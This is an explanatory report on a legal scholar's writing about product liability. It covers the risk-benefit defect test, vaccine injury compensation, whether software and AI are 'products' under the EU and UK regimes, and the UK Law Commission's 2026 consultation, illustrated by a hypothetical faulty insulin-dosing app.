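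Eleonora Rajneri, one of the eleven authors and Fairgrieve's co-author on software, disagrees with the test altogether. She compares medicines with bottles of soda. A bottler knows that a few bottles will explode. It can insure against the injuries and add a little to the price of every bottle, so the law makes it pay even if it took every precaution. The maker of a medicine with a known rate of serious side effects could do the same. Under a risk-benefit test, the maker escapes liability provided it gave a warning, even though the patient could not have used the warning to avoid the harm.

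Rajneri adds that the test creates a defence that is not on the Directive's closed list, and that judges would be repeating the regulator's work. In her view, courts should ask only whether the product was as safe as people could legitimately expect. She has some support from Advocate General Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice in a 2017 vaccine case that finding a defect does not necessarily require balancing costs and benefits. Fairgrieve and Goldberg read Bobek as unenthusiastic about the test but not as ruling it out.

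Her comparison is persuasive about who can best bear the cost, but less so about what a defect is. An exploding bottle differs from the others in its batch, whereas a medicine with a rare side effect may be exactly as its maker intended. Calling a medicine defective whenever it seriously hurt someone would make the company an insurer against almost every serious side effect.

The article's conclusion depends on the word "entitled". If courts measured what people actually expect, they would have no reason to consider risks and benefits. The authors think this would make the word meaningless and hold producers liable for not meeting unrealistic expectations. They suggest that people treat the rare accidents of self-driving cars as proof that the cars are unsafe, and may expect digital technology to be perfectly safe. Liability on that basis could slow development or, more probably, give Europeans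 worse access to new products. The authors admit that they know of no research on whether expectations are outpacing safety in this way.

They prefer an objective standard, under which a court decides how much safety people may reasonably demand. They doubt that the American comparison of design costs fits the Directive, but most of them accept weighing a product's overall benefits against its risks. Courts would then probably tolerate some unavoidable risk in medicines, and might expect complete safety from products that are only for entertainment. They add that society should not neglect people injured by useful medicines.

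### Covid-19 products and vaccine injury

A vaccine can save many lives and still seriously injure a few people. A court that weighs risks against benefits may well find no defect, and then the manufacturer owes the injured nothing. If nobody could have discovered the side effect in advance, the development risk defence may also protect the manufacturer. In *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, Borghetti (2023) cites Fairgrieve's textbook to show that Margaret Thatcher's government had demanded this defence.

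In 2018 Fairgrieve published an article on compensation for vaccine damage in the UK, and he returned to the subject during the pandemic. In April 2020 the British government revealed that it had agreed to cover the legal liabilities of some companies rushing to make ventilators and other equipment. A BIICL commentary that month raised the question of whether the government should focus on the manufacturer or the patient. This was a good question because an injured patient still has to win a case against a company even when the government has agreed to cover the company's losses.

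The Forum held a webinar on emergency products in May. Fairgrieve then wrote *Products in a Pandemic* (2020), on liability for medical products, with Howells, Pilgerstorfer and Peter Feldschreiber, who had all spoken at the webinar. Univ-Droit also lists his 2021 article on the indemnity clause in the Commission's vaccine contract with AstraZeneca.

He, Howells, Søren Holm and Claas Kirchhelle argued for a bespoke compensation scheme for Covid-19 vaccine injuries, first in a 2020 briefing paper and then in the *Lancet* article. Britain already had a general scheme under the Vaccine Damage Payments Act 1979, which paid a fixed £120,000 to people whom a vaccine had severely disabled. By calling for a separate scheme, the four implied that neither this payment nor a product liability claim was an adequate remedy.

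In 2023 Fairgrieve, Borghetti, Goldberg and Samuel Dahan published a comparison of no-fault schemes for vaccine injury. These schemes generally pay without proof of carelessness or a defect. Denmark has had a state-funded no-fault scheme for medicines since the mid-1990s. It compensates patients for side effects worse than they can reasonably be expected to accept, and so keeps most of these cases out of product liability law.

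The compensation schemes that Fairgrieve has argued for cover only vaccines. A common argument for such schemes resembles the French rule on abnormal burdens in *Couitéas*: people accept vaccination partly to protect others, so the public has a reason to pay when it harms them. This argument does not extend easily to kettles or cars. Borghetti criticises the 1985 Directive more broadly. He considers it a poor way to protect consumers because people injured by foreign producers hardly ever seem to sue under it.

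## How did he come to write on software and AI, and what has he said?

Fairgrieve came to software through product liability, while the European Commission was reviewing the 1985 Directive. He has argued in print that the law should settle whether software is a "product". His known writing on new technology is brief and deals mainly with software and digital products, so it gives little basis for crediting him with opinions on AI.

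### The Commission's review and the Expert Group

In May 2018 the Commission published its fifth report on the Directive, along with a full evaluation. The Commission found the Directive broadly adequate, but thought digital technology had made terms such as "product" and "defect" harder to apply. It planned to issue guidance on these terms and set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to help. The group had two formations, one on product liability and one on new technologies, with different members and tasks.

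Fairgrieve was appointed to the product liability formation in 2018. BIICL says the formation's job was to review how the Directive was working and draft guidance on applying it. Member states, organisations and individual experts had seats on it.

A lawyer who attended the formation's first meeting that June described the discussion in Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*. One problem was whether the printer's user, its manufacturer or the supplier of the design should pay when a 3D-printed product injures someone. Members also discussed whether producers should bear the risk of defects that nobody could have foreseen, and whether claimants should be able to recover for purely financial loss or damage to personal data.

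Members also discussed older topics, including easing the burden of proof and extending the ten-year limit on claims to 20 years for products such as medicines. Another was whether a medicine's benefits should count when a court decides if it is defective, which was the subject of the 2021 comparative article. The Freshfields account does not attribute any of these points to individual members.

The Freshfields lawyer thought that changing the burden of proof or the time limit would require new legislation, not just guidance. The Commission seems to have come to a similar view. It apparently never issued the guidance, and in September 2022 it proposed a new directive.

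The Expert Group is best known for *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a report written by its new technologies formation and published in late 2019. Fairgrieve did not write it, and he is not among the 15 members named in CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU*. Two members of the product liability formation, the law firm Cooley and Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, had observer status.

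The report's proposals therefore cannot be attributed to him. They included strict liability for anyone who operates a risky technology, such as an AI-driven robot, in public, and a duty to build logging into new technology where appropriate. If a company failed to log what its system did, or would not share the logs, it would have to disprove the victim's case. The report rejected giving AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause can always be traced to an existing person or organisation.

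### The two articles of 2019

Fairgrieve and Rajneri's five-page article *Is Software a Product under the Product Liability Directive?* (2019) appeared in a German journal of international business law. It starts from the Directive's definition of a product as "all movables". In their abstract, they find it striking that nobody could yet say whether this included software, and call the position "clearly an unacceptable one" given how important new technology had become to the economy. They wanted the Commission to use its review and planned guidance to clarify this.

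The Directive's text did not make clear whether software was a product. Its definition says that "product" includes electricity, which can support either side. If electricity is a product although nobody can pick it up, software could be one too. But if the drafters thought they had to name electricity, perhaps they meant to exclude other intangible things. In 1988 Lord Cockfield, a vice-president of the Commission, told the European Parliament that the Directive did cover software, but the Commission's opinion does not bind the courts, so the question stayed open.

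The abstract does not state which answer the two authors preferred, but they probably wanted the Directive to cover at least some software. They expected clarification to improve consumer protection as well as give industry more certainty, and a decision that software was not a product would hardly have protected consumers. Their complaint was fair either way, because someone injured by faulty software would have had to pay for a test case to find out whether the Directive applied, and few people can afford that.

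Fairgrieve's other article that year, which he wrote alone, was *Reforming the European Product Liability Directive: Plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose?* (2019). It appeared in the *Journal of Personal Injury Law*, which is read mostly by English lawyers who handle injury claims. The subtitle, a French saying that the more things change, the more they stay the same, suggests some scepticism about the reform. He may have doubted that the Commission would change much, or that change was necessary. But a title ending in a question mark is poor evidence of what he concluded, and the French research archive HAL lists the article without an abstract.

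AI is not mentioned in the title or abstract of the software article. In the work discussed here, he comes closest to the subject in the passage on self-driving cars in the 2021 comparative article, a joint opinion by eleven authors.

### An app that gets a dose wrong

Suppose a man with diabetes downloads an app that calculates his insulin doses. The app misplaces a decimal point and tells him to inject 20 units instead of two. He does so, his blood sugar drops sharply and he suffers a brain injury. His rights depend on which law applies.

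Under the 1985 Directive, the claimant would first have to persuade a court that the app was a movable. The case would be easier if the same code were inside an insulin pump, because the pump is plainly a product, and a pump that delivers ten times the right dose is defective. West (2022) notes this difference between software on a physical object, such as a disc, and software supplied without one in *Changing Digital Landscape*, a paper for a British law firm.

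Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2021 left the man's position uncertain. In June the court considered an Austrian newspaper column on herbal remedies that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The app's developer could argue that a recommended dose is also just advice.

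In September the court held that software could be "goods" under a different law, the Commercial Agents Directive, even when the customer downloaded it. West thought this might be the first step towards a more modern approach. Bexis, who writes for the American blog Drug and Device Law, thinks the court's decisions on computerised information arguably conflict. They can be reconciled, because the newspaper only printed words while the app takes a patient's readings and processes them wrongly, but no claimant could have been sure that a court would accept this distinction.

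Even if the court accepted that the app was a product, the developer might have a defence. Under the 1985 Directive, courts generally judge a product as it was when the producer put it into circulation. If the app worked properly on the day the man downloaded it, and an update introduced the error a year later, the developer could argue that the defect did not exist when it put the app into circulation.

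The 2024 Directive removes most of these difficulties. It applies to software whether the user gets it on a device, by download or through the cloud. Baird (2025), also on Drug and Device Law, lists firmware, applications, AI systems and digital manufacturing files among the products covered. The Directive also covers some digital services connected to a product, such as one that uses a device's sensors to monitor the wearer's health. The man could therefore sue the developer without proving carelessness. The developer could not avoid liability by blaming its own update, because it remains responsible for software changes under its control.

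The claimant would still have to show that the app was defective and caused his injury, but the 2024 Directive makes this easier too. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It can presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

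However, a version of the app that reached the market before the December 2026 cut-off might still fall under the 1985 Directive. The new rules exclude free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. They also exclude mere information, so a developer might still try the argument from the horseradish case. That argument would be weak for an app that calculates, but much stronger for an e-book with a misprinted dosage table.

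In Britain the man would probably have no strict liability claim, because the 1987 Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that the Act typically applies to AI only where the AI is part of a tangible product. The taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its statement on AI is not binding, but a claimant with a downloaded app would have to argue against it.

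He would have to sue in negligence instead, and show that a reasonably careful developer would have found the error. If he had paid for the app, he might also sue in contract. A child whose parent had used the app to work out her dose generally could not sue in contract, because she had no contract with anyone. Northern Ireland is the exception within the UK, because its post-Brexit arrangements tie it to the EU's product liability rules.

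### Should software producers be strictly liable?

Industry objected to the new rules as unfair as well as costly. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, argues that strict liability for standalone software is neither justified nor proportionate. ECIPE considers software less likely to cause severe damage because it cannot physically act on people or property on its own. People generally accept that software has bugs, and developers can fix them quickly with remote updates.

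ECIPE also argues that developers often have little control over how other companies use their software. A small firm might write code for one purpose and find that a manufacturer has built it into a machine. Under strict liability, the firm could have to compensate an injured person even if it did not know of any defect and its contract with the manufacturer limited its liability.

A 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs about AI and automated vehicles had already responded to the general objection. It argued that negligence is hard to apply to software because it is unclear what a software producer ought to foresee or what counts as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove either. Strict liability also helps people who have no contract with the producer, such as a pedestrian hit by an automated car.

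The insulin app shows why ECIPE's point about physical harm is weak. Although the app never touches the patient, he injects the dose it calculates, and a wrong dose harms him as much as if a pump had delivered it. A later update protects other users but doesn't help him. People put up with bugs in a word processor, but they are entitled to expect much more safety from a medical calculator.

The objection about control is stronger, but it also applies to makers of physical components, and the law has long given them some protection. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The 2024 Directive also lets small software companies agree with a manufacturer that it will not pass its compensation bill on to them. The injured person can still sue the small company directly if its software was defective.

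There is less agreement about software whose harm is psychological. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* describes a growing number of American lawsuits alleging that unsafe designs by social media companies and AI chatbot providers contributed to addiction, depression and even suicide. The institute expects similar cases in Europe, and the 2024 Directive's definition of software includes any AI. The outcome will depend partly on whether a court regards the service as software or as closely enough connected with software. A claim about the design of a feed or chatbot would probably do better than one about a particular post, which looks more like information.

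### The British review and his recent talks

Fairgrieve has taken part in several public events since the EU adopted the 2024 Directive. On the evening of 13 May 2025, he spoke in Paris with Rajneri and the French law professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti on civil liability for defective products and the administrative regulation of product safety. The title of the poster, Société de législation comparée's *La responsabilité civile du fait des produits défectueux* (2025), does not mention software or AI. The subject is relevant to both because regulators approve some digital products before they are sold, and courts then have to decide how much weight to give that approval. Rajneri had already objected to judges repeating the regulator's work. The poster does not include Fairgrieve's remarks on the subject.

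By the end of that year Britain had begun its own reform. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), published on 8 December, state that the 1987 Act is "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of technological progress. The commission proposed to consider whether "product" should include downloaded software, the question Fairgrieve and Rajneri had raised about the Directive six years earlier.

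It also identified difficulties particular to AI. Even the developers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it did, so an injured person may find it very hard to prove a defect. A system that adapts after sale is hard to fit into a law that judges products as they were when supplied. It is also unclear how much safety people are entitled to expect from a system that acts autonomously. CMS's *Product Liability reform* highlighted that the terms of reference added the definition of "producer" to the issues in the commission's earlier scoping questionnaire.

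BIICL's Product Liability Forum held an event on the project with the Law Commission on 4 February 2026. BIICL's *Reforming UK Product Liability Law* lists Lord Justice Stuart-Smith as chair and two speakers from the commission: Solène Rowan, the commissioner for commercial and common law, and David Roberts. Fairgrieve was the contact for places but was not listed as a speaker.

Fairgrieve joined a panel on 4 June at the law firm Freshfields, during London International Disputes Week. Freshfields' *London International Disputes Week* (2026) also lists Rowan, Laura Farris of the communications firm FGS Global, the barrister Prashant Popat KC and the chair, Andrew Austin of Freshfields. The organisers' publicity mentioned digital technology and AI as reasons for uncertainty about the law, but it does not show what Fairgrieve thinks about either.

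The commission opened its consultation on 8 October 2026 with *Product liability: consultation paper*. The commission provisionally proposes a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems, whether supplied in a physical object or digitally. A download would count as a supply. If Parliament enacted this, the man with the insulin app could claim under the 1987 Act, just as someone burned by a kettle can.

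The Law Commission's definition would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms. The 2024 Directive is less explicit, so claimants under it may have to argue that a platform counts as software. Online marketplaces and companies that store and dispatch goods for other sellers could also become liable, and people could claim for the destruction or corruption of their data. The commission also wants a new framework for psychiatric harm, which would matter a great deal in claims over chatbots or social media.

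To make proof easier in some cases, the commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, under which the court would assume a defect unless the defendant proved otherwise. It also suggests a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The presumption is broadly in line with Fairgrieve and Goldberg's argument in their textbook that claimants should not have to explain why a product failed. But it is also close to what the EU has enacted, so the similarity is not evidence that the commission took the idea from them.

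Producers would keep their existing defences, adapted for digital products. The ten-year cut-off for claims, known as the long-stop, would start again if a producer substantially modified the product. It would rise to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. The reset is important for software because a developer can sell an app once and go on changing it for years. Its effect will depend largely on which updates count as substantial. Redesigning a dose calculator surely should count, unlike changing a colour scheme.

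The government may go further on insecure software. Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government had promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the commission's work. A single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Even if the 1987 Act covered software, it would not help with most losses of that sort, because it excludes businesses' lost profits.

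The Law Commission's consultation is open until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to enact them. Until it does, British users of downloaded software will probably have to prove negligence, while people in the EU can rely on strict liability for the same app.
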